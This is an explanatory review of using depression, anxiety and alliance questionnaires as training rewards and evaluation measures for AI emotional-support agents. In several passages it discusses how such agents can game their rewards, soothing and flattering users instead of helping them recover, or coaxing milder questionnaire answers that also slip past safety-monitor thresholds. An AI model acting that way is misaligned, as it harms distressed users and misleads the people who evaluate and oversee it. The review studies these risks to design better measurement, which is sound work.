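# Clinical questionnaires as rewards and evaluation criteria for AI support agents

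## Support agents, mood proxies and clinical questionnaires

A support agent is an AI system that converses with people about distress. Some companies sell these systems as therapy and others as wellness products, and many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT instead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a survey of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 8% did so weekly. Most (68%) had used a general-purpose assistant, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship.

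Developers need a numerical measure of whether a support agent helps, both to decide which behaviour to strengthen during training and to evaluate the trained agent. They often use a mood proxy, a quick stand-in for benefit based on the conversation, such as a classifier's estimate of how positive the user sounds at the end. Clinical researchers measure benefit with questionnaires, and it is an open question whether these would also work for training and evaluating agents.

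Four questionnaires matter most here. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) measures how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled a person over the past two weeks. The Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety. The short revised Working Alliance Inventory (WAI-SR) has 12 items on the working alliance, which is the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. With the Session Rating Scale (SRS), a client gives the therapist four ratings of a single session right after it ends.

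### How a reward changes an agent

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, and before each fragment it assigns a probability to everything it could write next. Its policy is the full set of these probabilities across all possible conversations. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. The agent holds a conversation, a scoring rule gives the conversation a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that choices that led to a high reward become more likely. After many rounds, the agent tends to do whatever scores well.

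The training method that shaped most of today's assistants uses a score that comes from people. Raters compare candidate replies and say which they prefer (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Position*), and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. The raters judge a reply when they read it, so the score doesn't reflect what happens to the user a month later.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a support agent without human raters. A second language model plays a person in difficulty, with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of the agent's replies, this simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes its next message. The conversation stops when the simulated user reaches its goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is the final emotion score divided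 by 100. Training on 500 such scenarios raised a small open model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark that works the same way. Praise and expressions of empathy became much more frequent, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards genuine empathy, but one would also expect it from the agent's instructions, which told it to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

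Their best model learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each change small. For every choice, PPO estimates an advantage, A: how much better things turned out than the model could expect at that point. It also computes r, the probability of the choice under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training then maximizes the average of

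min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip holds r inside a narrow band around 1. Suppose a soothing phrase had a probability of 10% and led to a better reward than expected, and that ε is 0.2. The update gains by making the phrase more likely up to 12%, and gains nothing beyond that. This limits speed, not direction. If soothing phrases go on scoring well, the next update starts from 12%.

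### A mood proxy at work

Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, set out a reward with all its parts and weights in view. They trained GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards, to suggest replies to therapists, and they intended it as an aid for clinicians rather than something for patients to use alone. The training dialogues come from *In Treatment*, a television drama about therapy, and every line carries one of seven emotion labels. For each patient line the model writes a reply and then a label for the therapist's own emotion. The reward is

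total = 1.1 × text quality + 1.2 × emotional alignment + 1.1 × relevance + 0.7 × empathy + 0.7 × positive sentiment

Emotional alignment has the largest weight, a quarter of the sum. It compares the model's label with a target label. An exact match earns a reward, as does a label from the right broad class (positive, negative or neutral), while a conflicting label earns a penalty. In one sample, a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder reports flashbacks from an accident. The model offers to talk about it and labels the therapist "neutral". If the target was also "neutral", the model earns the reward whether or not the patient is any less afraid. This proxy is therefore a less direct measure of the patient's state than most, because it scores the helper's stance.

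After training, the model's labels were right 99.34% of the time, against 66.96% for the original GPT-2. A larger language model then graded 100 of the trained model's replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave them an average of 1.64 for emotional validation and 1.49 for practical helpfulness. Zhang and Ive thought about 20 of the replies deserved better grades, and a model as limited as GPT-2 could not be expected to write eloquent therapy replies. Still, the model got a near-perfect proxy score while its replies were graded poorly. Zhang and Ive also acknowledge that neutral labels dominate the therapist lines and that the model overfitted towards them, so some of the 99.34% may only reflect a tendency to output "neutral".

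Other designs score the user's side of the conversation. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) gives a reward of +1 if the simulated user's next emotion is positive, 0 if it is neutral, and −1 if it is negative. In *EIBench* (2026), a simulated user adjusts its anger and its trust by up to eight points after each reply, and is told not to let "a single nice line" count for much. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) includes a therapy-chatbot environment in which a model predicts the rating, from 1 to 10, that the user would give the latest reply.

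Mood proxies are attractive because they are available within seconds for every conversation and take little computing time, whereas a PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks and needs a person willing to fill it in. Anderson and colleagues argue that this difference alone is enough to pull training towards proxies, because optimization tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. The proxies do have some value, since relief at the end of a bad evening is a real benefit, and someone who leaves a conversation feeling worse may not come back.

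Rewarding a support agent for improving a user's mood becomes a problem when the user feels better during the conversation but does not recover. In an invented example, a user named Dana has slept badly for a month and has stopped answering her friends. One evening she tells a support agent that she feels useless and is dreading a dinner on Saturday. The agent praises her honesty, agrees that anyone in her place would be exhausted, and describes cancelling as a form of self-care. Her messages become more cheerful, and she ends by thanking the agent warmly. A classifier scores her first message 0.2 for positivity and her last 0.8, so the conversation earns a high reward. Dana cancels the dinner. Two weeks later she is sleeping no better, has seen nobody, and reports the same symptoms as often as before. If the agent had brought up her sleep and suggested going to the dinner for half an hour,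 she might have ended with a grudging promise to try, and the classifier would probably have scored that conversation lower.

Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, give a small real example of that last step. An emotion classifier they used gave a score of 0.758 to a perfunctory "Thank you" and 0.583 to a message in which a help-seeker showed a willingness to change while admitting that it would not be easy. Two messages prove little about classifiers in general. But Kim and colleagues also used this classifier to decide when to end a test conversation, which they did once the score reached 0.6 and the seeker had expressed gratitude. If the scores and the threshold are on the same scale, the session would have ended after the thank-you but not after the message about change.

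In a randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked every weekday for four weeks with an AI model that behaved, to varying degrees, either like a warm would-be friend or like a cool, formal tool. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive after conversations with the warm versions than with the cool ones. At the end of the month, the difference on a combined score from validated scales of depression, anxiety and well-being was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The participants were ordinary adults, many of whom presumably had few symptoms of depression to begin with, so the trial is weak evidence about what an agent could do for patients. It is much better evidence that momentary mood can improve without a measurable change in the outcomes clinicians care about.

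### What "validated" means

A questionnaire counts as validated when studies have shown how its scores behave for a given purpose and group of people. The usual framework is COSMIN, an international effort to improve the choice of health measures. Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues (2016), in *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*, describe nine measurement properties in three domains: reliability, validity and responsiveness. They also insist on separating the outcome (what to measure) from the instrument (how to measure it). Developers who start from an available classifier get the order wrong, because they choose the instrument before the outcome.

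*Implementation outcome instruments for use in physical healthcare settings* defines reliability roughly as the degree to which a score stays the same across different assessors, or on a retest when nothing has changed. Someone whose depression is steady should score about the same on Tuesday as on Monday. The difference that always remains is measurement error. The items of a scale should also correlate with one another, which is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. *Measurement properties of depression questionnaires in patients with diabetes* uses an alpha between 0.70 and 0.90 as its criterion.

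Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its makers intend it to measure, and a reliable instrument is not necessarily valid. Wang and colleagues call their emotion score "verifiable" because the simulated user derives each change through explicit, repeatable steps, which is a claim about consistency. As evidence of validity, they cite the score's correlation with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. This correlation supports the score as a measure of how understood a person feels, but it does not show that a higher score means fewer symptoms.

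Responsiveness is a questionnaire's ability to detect change in what it measures. A questionnaire may distinguish depressed people from others quite well, but its scores may still change too little when a depressed person starts to recover.

This evidence applies to the patient group and type of respondent it was collected from. Reviewers examine depression questionnaires separately in patients with diabetes because tiredness and changes in appetite raise a depression score but can also come from diabetes. In *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), a language model judges a therapist agent by answering two questionnaires, labelled "session satisfaction" and "working alliance", with items such as "The therapist made me feel close to it." Psychotherapy research also uses the term "working alliance", but no client answered these questionnaires. *CARE* (2026) likewise uses language models to estimate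 how clients perceive the alliance. These estimates may be good, but showing this requires comparing them with real clients' ratings, and existing evidence for the WAI-SR is not a substitute for that comparison.

A questionnaire's purpose matters in the same way. A screening study compares questionnaire scores with clinical diagnoses at one point in time. A good result means that the score finds people who probably need further assessment, not that a drop in the score is a sound target for training. There is some evidence for the PHQ-9 beyond screening, and *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* notes that it responds to treatment. In treatment studies, though, the therapist tries to relieve the depression and the questionnaire records the result. Training selects behaviour for its effect on the questionnaire itself, and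 an agent can lower a depression score without relieving the depression, for instance by coaxing a person to describe the same fortnight more cheerfully. None of COSMIN's nine properties covers what happens to a measure when a system learns to change the scores.

### Four uses of one score

Suppose Dana's PHQ-9 total falls from 17 to 12 over six weeks with a support agent. If training rewards the agent for that drop, the agent becomes more likely to repeat with later users whatever it did in those weeks, even if Dana improved because she changed jobs.

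Errors in questionnaire scores matter less when the scores are used for evaluation than when they are used as rewards. In evaluation, the same fall in a user's score does not change the agent. An evaluator averages it with the results of many other users and compares that average with the average for people who did not have the agent. Averaging partly cancels errors in individual scores, and the comparison group accounts for changes with other causes, such as a new job or the passage of time.

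A safety monitor checks individual users for deterioration. In a trial where UK adults discussed personal problems or hobbies with a chatbot, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*) distinguish average effects on well-being from clinically significant deterioration in individuals. They name two signs of such deterioration: a score that crosses a threshold, and a reliable change, meaning one too large to be due to measurement error. An agent can do well on average while a few of its users get worse, so an agent that passes an evaluation still needs a monitor.

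The fourth use is feedback to the helper during care, which is the purpose of the SRS. The score informs only the next session with the same client. One system can use scores as both feedback and reward. In *Can reinforcement learning effectively prevent depression relapse?*, Byeon (2025) lists the PHQ-9 as a possible part of the "state", the information about a patient that an agent has when it chooses what to do, and a reduction in symptom scores as a possible reward. An agent that picks a gentler exercise after receiving a score of 17 is using feedback, while one that learns which actions lower the score from 17 to 12 is training on a reward. A developer can give an agent the score as feedback without training it to lower the score.

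Using one score for several of these purposes causes problems. Wang and colleagues used the same language model, by default, to play the simulated user in training and evaluation, so the rise to 79.2 mainly shows that the agent learned to satisfy that simulator. A developer who trained an agent on the PHQ-9 and then reported PHQ-9 results would face the same doubt and need another measure to resolve it. Safety monitoring would also become less reliable, because an agent that coaxes people into milder answers also keeps their scores below the alarm threshold.

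## What the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 can and cannot detect

The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 both measure how often a person has been bothered by each problem on a list over the last two weeks. The person marks each problem "not at all" (0 points), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) or "nearly every day" (3), and the score is the sum of the points.

The nine problems in the PHQ-9 are little interest or pleasure in doing things, low mood or hopelessness, sleeping badly or too much, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, being noticeably slow or restless, and thoughts of death or self-harm. They match the nine criteria for major depression in DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual in use when the PHQ-9 was developed. The seven problems in the GAD-7 are nervousness, being unable to stop worrying, worrying too much about different things, trouble relaxing,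 restlessness, irritability, and fear that something awful might happen. Both forms end with an unscored question about how much the problems interfere with work, home life and relationships.

This format counts days, so it misses changes in intensity. Someone who was desperate every day in May and gloomy every day in June scores the same in both months. The total score also doesn't show which symptoms produced it. A person who sleeps badly, feels tired, has no appetite and cannot concentrate nearly every day scores 12 on the PHQ-9, the same as a person who has no interest in anything, a low mood, a sense of failure and thoughts of death nearly every day.

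### The cut-off of 10

*The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) tested the depression scale on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics. A mental health professional who did not know the scores interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone within 48 hours. A score of 10 or more identified 88% of the patients with major depression (the sensitivity), and 88% of those without it scored below 10 (the specificity).

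Despite those percentages, most patients who scored 10 or more did not have major depression, because only 7% of the sample had it. Of the 103 interviewed patients who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had neither. If 20% of a support agent's users had major depression instead of 7%, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 65% of the high scorers true cases. A clinician would still have to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making a diagnosis.

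Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, started from 13 candidate questions and kept the seven that correlated best with the total score. They gave the questionnaire to 2,740 adults in 15 primary care clinics, and interviewers assessed 965 of them. Of those interviewed who scored 10 or more, only 29% had generalized anxiety disorder. The GAD-7 targets that one disorder, so a user with social phobia or post-traumatic stress may need a different questionnaire.

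| | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0–27 | 0–21 |
| Severity bands | 0–4 minimal, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe, 20–27 severe | 0–4 minimal, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–21 severe |
| Sensitivity and specificity at 10 | 88% and 88% | 89% and 82% |
| Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.89 in primary care | 0.92 |
| Retest reliability | 0.84, within 48 hours | 0.83, within a week |
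| Standard deviation among patients with the disorder | 6.1 | 4.7 |

Kroenke and colleagues chose 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the PHQ-9's severity boundaries partly because clinicians can remember them, and other boundaries worked about as well. A fall from 10 to 9 therefore means no more than a fall from 9 to 8. Across the whole range, though, higher scores go with worse daily functioning. Primary care patients with minimal scores reported that symptoms had disrupted their usual activities on an average of 2.4 days in the past three months, compared with 28.1 days for patients with severe scores.

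The two scales also overlap. The GAD-7 correlated at 0.75 with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about death and self-harm. If an agent lowers both scores, the second drop therefore adds less evidence than a drop on an independent measure would.

The validation studies by Kroenke and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues did not follow patients through treatment, so they could not test how well the scores reflect recovery. Both teams left that question to later trials.

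### How large a change has to be

To count as reliable, a change has to exceed measurement error, which researchers usually estimate with the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 6 and a retest reliability of 0.84, a PHQ-9 score has a standard error of measurement of 6 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.4 points. The difference between two scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is √2 × 2.4 = 3.4 points. If a person's depression is steady, 95% of retests should fall within 1.96 × 3.4 = 6.7 points of the first score. Scores are whole numbers, so a change must be at least 7 points to count as reliable.

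Data from patients support the estimate. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) pooled two British depression trials with 1,122 patients. At each visit, patients reported whether they felt better, the same or worse. In the trial with milder cases, the PHQ-9 changes of patients who felt "about the same" had a standard deviation of 3.2 to 3.6 points, close to the 3.4 that the formula predicts.

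The threshold depends on which reliability figure goes into the formula. For the PHQ-9, the retest figure gives 6.7 points (7 in whole points), while Cronbach's alpha, 0.89, gives about 5.5 (6). For the GAD-7, the retest figure gives 5.4 (6) and alpha gives 3.7 (4). Bauer-Staeb and colleagues report that England's primary care therapy services use 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7, matching the alpha results. But alpha only describes how well the items agree on a single occasion, not how much scores vary from day to day. The GAD-7 threshold of 4 looks especially lenient. Patients who felt about the same had GAD-7 changes with a standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.6, so many of them would have moved by 4 points through noise alone. For judging a single user, 7 points on the PHQ-9 and 6 on the GAD-7 are safer thresholds.

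A minimal important difference is the smallest drop in score that a patient notices. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues defined it as the drop at which a patient has a 50% chance of reporting that they feel better. On average this was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it rose steeply with the starting score. On the PHQ-9, it was 3 points for patients who started at 10, 6 for those who started at 17, and 8 for those who started at 20. Even with thresholds adjusted for the starting score, the classification differed from patients' own reports 28% of the time.

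Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, found a lower figure. They questioned 400 British primary care patients four times, two weeks apart. A drop of about 2 points on the PHQ-9 best separated those who felt better from those who felt the same. For moderately ill patients, they recommend a reduction of about 20% as a guide. The two studies' figures differ partly because Bauer-Staeb and colleagues included a trial of people whose depression had not responded to medication.

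The number of points that counts as an improvement also depends on the measure used to define improvement. *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* (2026) analyses a different depression scale, the clinician-rated Montgomery-Åsberg scale. An improvement corresponded to about 8 points on that scale when defined by a clinician's overall impression, and to about 11 when defined by the PHQ-9.

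Two further rules are in common use for the PHQ-9. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression* attributes a 5-point criterion to Löwe and colleagues. The stricter rule comes from the validation study, where Kroenke and colleagues suggested, as a first approximation, that the score should halve and also end below 10. Dana, the invented user whose PHQ-9 fell from 17 to 12 over six weeks, has improved by some of these standards and not by others:

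| Rule for the PHQ-9 | Required of someone starting at 17 | Does a fall to 12 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Best separation of "better" from "same" (Kounali and colleagues) | about 2 points | yes |
| Löwe's criterion | 5 points | yes |
| 50% chance of feeling better (Bauer-Staeb and colleagues) | 6 points | no |
| Reliable change, English services | 6 points | no |
| Reliable change, retest reliability of 0.84 | 7 points | no |
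| Halved and below 10 (Kroenke and colleagues) | a final score of 8 or less | no |

An evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the scores. Under these rules, a person may well feel better even though their score has changed too little to distinguish from measurement error. Averaging over many users largely avoids this problem. With 100 users, measurement error in the mean change is about 0.34 points, compared with 3.4 for a single user, so an average improvement of 2 points is easy to detect even if hardly any individual user shows a reliable change. Detecting an improvement does not show that the agent caused it.

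### Why high scores fall by themselves

People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and a score taken at that moment is likely to be higher than their usual one. On a retest, it drifts back towards the average. The expected size of this regression to the mean follows from the reliability:

expected retest = population mean + reliability × (first score − population mean)

If a population has a mean of 8 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.84, a person who scores 16 has an expected retest score of 8 + 0.84 × 8 = 14.7, a drop of 1.3 points without any real change. A person who scores 2 should rise to about 3 by the same formula.

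The effect grows over longer periods because the correlation between two scores weakens as people's circumstances change. If the correlation over six weeks were 0.6, the person who scored 16 would score 12.8 on average at the end. Some of that drop would be real relief, but it would have come with time anyway and should not be credited to the agent.

Scores fall even among patients who notice no improvement. In the milder of the two trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues analysed, the scores of patients who felt about the same fell by 0.95 points between the start and the first follow-up, then by 0.42 and 0.22 over the next two intervals. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, with the largest fall straight after enrolment. Kounali and colleagues also found lower scores on retest among patients who felt the same, in a study that offered no treatment of its own. Evaluating an agent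 by its users' before-and-after scores therefore requires a comparison group whose scores started equally high.

### What the two-week window does to early scores

If a user fills in the PHQ-9 before and after a twenty-minute conversation with a support agent, both forms cover almost the same fourteen days. A lower second score is therefore either noise or a sign that the user now judges those days less harshly. In the second case, the PHQ-9 serves as a slow and inefficient proxy for mood.

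Three days are also too few for the PHQ-9 to show a full recovery. Suppose someone had all nine problems every day, for the maximum score of 27, and all of them disappeared at the first conversation. Three days later, this person would still have had each problem on 11 of the last 14 days. The mildest accurate answer would be "more than half the days", so the lowest accurate score would be 18. After a week, the count would be 7 of 14 days, and "several days" would be accurate. The score could reach zero only after two full weeks.

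One option is to shorten the recall period. Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues (2025) did this in an open trial (one without a control group), reported in *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*. They gave 50 American students with elevated symptoms access to a chatbot called Wayhaven for a week. The students completed the PHQ-8 and GAD-7 at the start, after their first session and at the end of the week. The researchers adjusted the recall periods so that the time before, during and after use would not overlap. They do not give the new wording, and elsewhere they still describe both scales as covering two weeks.

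| Average score | Before | After one session | After one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | 13.50 | 13.46 | 10.17 |
| GAD-7 | 14.00 | 11.14 | 9.76 |

The depression score did not change after one session, as expected of a measure that covers two weeks, although 62% of the students said their mental wellness had improved. But the anxiety score fell by almost 3 points immediately, when the students had no new days to report on. If the recall periods really did not overlap, the form after the first session could only refer to the session itself, and "more than half the days" is a meaningless answer about a conversation of roughly 15 minutes.

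The drop over the week is harder to dismiss, but it has several possible explanations. The researchers selected students for high scores, the study had no control group, and 9 of the 50 students did not return the last survey. Reyes-Portillo and colleagues say they cannot attribute the improvement to Wayhaven. Their report also lists a maximum GAD-7 score of 23 at the start, but the scale only goes up to 21, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

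Shortening the window can be reasonable, and Spitzer and colleagues suggested that a period such as the past week might work better in treatment trials. But it changes what the answers mean. Someone who had four bad days last week and none the week before would truthfully answer "several days" on the original form (4 of 14 days, 1 point) and "more than half the days" on a one-week form (4 of 7 days, 2 points). The severity bands, the cut-off of 10 and the thresholds for change apply only to the two-week form, so a developer who shortens the window has to establish them again. At the very least, every measurement in a study should use the same window. It is simpler to keep the original wording and wait two weeks.

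### Repeated use and different populations

Averaging four scores from a repeated questionnaire halves the standard error, from 2.4 points to 1.2, if the errors are independent. But four scores with non-overlapping two-week windows take eight weeks to collect, and people drop out. In the study by Kounali and colleagues, researchers visited patients at home or met them at their doctor's surgery, and 400 of the 559 who gave data at the first interview completed all four over six weeks. An app that relies on reminders will probably lose more. The patients who dropped out had started with similar scores to the others, but a developer cannot assume the same of an app's users, who may leave because they have recovered or because they have given up on the app.

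More frequent measurement also produces more false alarms. Even with the strict 7-point threshold, about 2.5% of stable users will seem to have deteriorated on any one retest. In a service with 10,000 stable users, that is about 250 people each time. A safety monitor built on these scores needs a second step, such as a repeat questionnaire or a call from a clinician, to identify who is actually getting worse.

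Researchers have only partly settled whether a given score means the same thing in different groups. The cut-off of 10 has worked reasonably well in translated versions. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Health in Patients with Myasthenia Gravis* gives a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94% for a Chinese version. *Sex Difference in the Association between High-sensitivity C-reactive Protein and Depression* gives 82% and 90% for a Korean one, and *Meaning-Centred Coping Predicted Lower Depressive Symptoms among Caregivers with Complicated Grief* gives 87% and 82% for a Malaysian one. But these figures concern screening, and they provide little evidence about whether a 5-point drop represents the same relief in each group.

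Researchers also disagree about what the PHQ-9 total measures. They use factor analysis to test whether the items rise and fall together, as they should if they all reflect one underlying condition. *Profiles of depression in a treatment‐seeking Hispanic population* cites support for a single factor among both English- and Spanish-speaking Hispanic people. *Factorial validity of the Twi versions of five measures of mental health*, a study from Ghana, lists research on both sides, including many analyses that found two factors, typically one for bodily symptoms and one for mood. Where two factors fit better, an agent could lower the total by improving sleep and appetite while leaving the person just as unhappy. Checking the item scores as well as the total would reveal this.

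Women in the GAD-7 validation study had a mean score of 6.1 and men 4.6, although the cut-off worked about equally well for both. If two agents serve different kinds of users, their users' average scores may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the agents' quality.

### When a chatbot asks the questions

A support agent could administer the questionnaire itself. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to do this. HopeBot starts with open conversation, moves on to the PHQ-9 within 20 turns, and finishes with the score, an explanation and suggestions for support. It presents the nine items one at a time. Users reply in their own words, and the model assigns each reply to one of the four standard answers. If a reply is vague, such as "maybe sometimes?", HopeBot offers those four answers and asks again.

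In a test of HopeBot, 132 adults in the UK and China completed the PHQ-9 on their own and then went through it with the chatbot in the same session. The intraclass correlation between the two scores was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were identical for 45% of participants, the median difference was 1 point, and HopeBot's scores were not systematically higher or lower. Small differences near the cutoffs still put 28% of participants in a different severity band.

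Some of this agreement probably comes from memory, because participants had just answered the same nine questions. Guo and colleagues list recall bias among the study's limitations. Everyone also completed the forms in the same order. Few participants were seriously depressed, with only 14 of the 132 scoring 15 or more on the form they filled in alone. Agreement with a self-report also does not make the score accurate as a diagnosis. Still, the study shows that a language model can turn spoken answers into PHQ-9 scores without large or one-sided errors, at least with mostly young, well-educated participants.

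About 70% of participants preferred HopeBot to completing the form alone, and of the 75 who explained which result they trusted more, 53 chose the chatbot's. A third of all participants had asked it to clarify an item or the scoring, which suggests that some people find the paper form unclear. But explanations can also influence people's answers, and a few participants said that the prompts made them overthink theirs.

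This is a serious drawback when the agent is being evaluated. A user who has just had a warm conversation may not want to tell the same agent that it did not help, and the agent has many chances to nudge an unclear answer towards a milder one. A fixed form with the original wording, completed outside the conversation, avoids both problems but is less convenient. If a developer wants the agent to ask the questions, people other than its users should check a sample of its scores against the standard form.

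### Item 9

The last question of the PHQ-9, item 9, is about thoughts "that you would be better off dead or of hurting yourself". Under the diagnostic rules, this symptom counts if it was present at all, while the others count only if they were present on more than half the days. In the total score, however, a point for item 9 counts the same as a point for poor appetite.

The total score can therefore fall even as thoughts of death or self-harm become more frequent. Suppose that Dana's item 9 rose from 0 to 2 in the six weeks in which her total fell from 17 to 12. Because her other answers improved by 7 points, the evaluation would record a 5-point improvement, even though she now has these thoughts on more than half the days. An evaluator who stores only totals would miss this. Every report should list item 9 separately, and every monitoring system should have a separate alert for it that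 is triggered even by a rise from 0 to 1.

Item 9 of the PHQ-9 covers both a passing thought that life is not worth living and an urge to injure oneself, so someone has to ask a follow-up question to find out which a person means. Guo and colleagues note that interviews with a clinician detect suicidal thoughts more reliably than forms that people fill in alone, so a score of zero on this item does not prove that a person is safe.

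Whoever collects answers to item 9 of the PHQ-9 must decide in advance who sees them, how soon, and what they do if one arrives at two in the morning. HopeBot has a basic version of such a plan. Certain keywords, such as references to self-harm, interrupt the session, and the user receives a prepared supportive message and a referral. In the UK the referral is to the helplines Samaritans and Shout, and in China it is to major psychiatric hospitals. A keyword trigger alone could miss a user who answers "several days" to item 9, so the item's score should also trigger this response.

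Some researchers avoid the issue by using the PHQ-8, as in the Wayhaven trial, which omits the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Scores on the two questionnaires correlate highly, and the PHQ-8 measures average severity almost as well. Omitting the question removes the duty to act on the answer, but a support agent that talks to distressed people without supervision will still have users who would have answered yes.

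## What working-alliance and session ratings add

Ratings of the working alliance and of single sessions are attractive to developers because users can give them as soon as each chat ends, while a PHQ-9 score can take up to two weeks to reflect a change in symptoms. Unlike a mood classifier's output, these ratings also have decades of psychotherapy research behind them. Clients who report a better alliance tend to finish treatment with fewer symptoms, but the link is modest, and most of the evidence concerns human therapists.

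### Goals, tasks and bond

In the 1970s, the psychologist Edward Bordin set out the three parts of the alliance (goals, tasks and bond). One part can be weak while another is strong. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes an exchange from the fifth session of a therapy for generalized anxiety. The client trusts the therapist as "the expert" and wants to be told what to do, but calls the thought diary they had agreed on "damned silly stuff". The bond seems sound, but the agreement on tasks seems weak. The therapist asks what is wrong with the diary, rather than dropping it or insisting on it, and the client turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at an old, wilder self might bring up.

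The Working Alliance Inventory consists of statements about Bordin's three parts of the alliance. The short revised version, the WAI-SR, has four statements for each part. Clients rate how often each statement is true, from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and the score is the average rating. Typical statements are about whether the client and therapist respect each other and whether they agree on what the client most needs to work on.

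Researchers have used many other scales. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 in the studies they reviewed, and about half of those studies used some form of the inventory. The best-established scales share less than half of their variance with one another, so a score on one does not translate into a score on another.

### Ratings after every session

The Session Rating Scale (SRS) is shorter still. Scott Miller, Barry Duncan and colleagues designed it for everyday practice, along with a companion form, the Outcome Rating Scale (ORS). Each form has four 10-centimetre lines. The client marks each line, further to the right for a better rating, and the distances from the left end, in centimetres, add up to a total between 0 and 40.

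| | Outcome Rating Scale | Session Rating Scale |
|---|---|---|
| When the client fills it in | At the start of a session | At the end of a session |
| Period covered | The past week | The session itself |
| The four lines | Personal well-being; close relationships; work, school and friendships; life overall | Feeling heard and respected; working on what the client wanted; fit of the therapist's approach; the session overall |
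| Usual cut-off | 25 for adults; lower scores are typical of people in treatment | 36; a lower score is a reason to ask what should change |

The first three lines of the SRS roughly match Bordin's bond, goals and tasks. The form is meant to start a conversation. If a client rates the therapist's approach 6 out of 10, the therapist has a reason to ask what would suit the client better, before the client quietly stops coming.

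Session ratings appeal to developers because they are plentiful. If 1,000 users each have three chats a week and rate all of them, a developer collects 6,000 session ratings in two weeks but only 1,000 follow-up PHQ-9 scores. Each rating also applies to a single conversation, which makes it much easier to use as a reward. The ORS is less convenient because, like the PHQ-9, it mostly covers the days before the chat.

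### What a better alliance is worth in symptoms

Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 clients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% interval 0.256 to 0.299), and it was almost the same in 23 samples from internet-based therapy (0.275). Only 2% of the samples had a negative correlation, and there was no sign that journals had left out unfavourable results.

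Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that go along with differences in the other:

0.278² = 0.077, or about 8%

The remaining 92% of the differences in outcome go along with other things. To express the link in PHQ-9 points, suppose that final scores have a standard deviation of 5, and that the correlation is entirely due to the alliance making people better. Raising the alliance by one standard deviation would then lower the final score by

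0.278 × 5 = 1.4 points

That is a large increase in alliance, enough to move an average client past about a third of the others. The gain is still well under 3.7 points, the change at which half of the patients in the trials Bauer-Staeb and colleagues analysed said they felt better. If the correlation is only partly causal, the gain is smaller.

The figure of 0.278 is also slightly too high for a developer who wants an early signal. Alliance ratings from the last sessions of a therapy correlated with outcome at 0.30, but those from the first five sessions only at 0.22, which reduces the gain to 1.1 points. By the end, clients already know how the therapy has gone, and this can affect what they say about the therapist. The correlation also varied between groups, and was 0.14 in people with substance use disorders and 0.15 in people with eating disorders. For young people, *Alliance and Treatment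 Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* reports 0.18 in therapies that involve the family, and cites earlier estimates for youth therapy between 0.14 and 0.22.

### Whether the alliance causes the improvement

A correlation between alliance ratings and symptom improvement could arise because a good alliance relieves symptoms, because people who are already recovering like their therapist more, or because some people get on well with therapists and would have recovered anyway.

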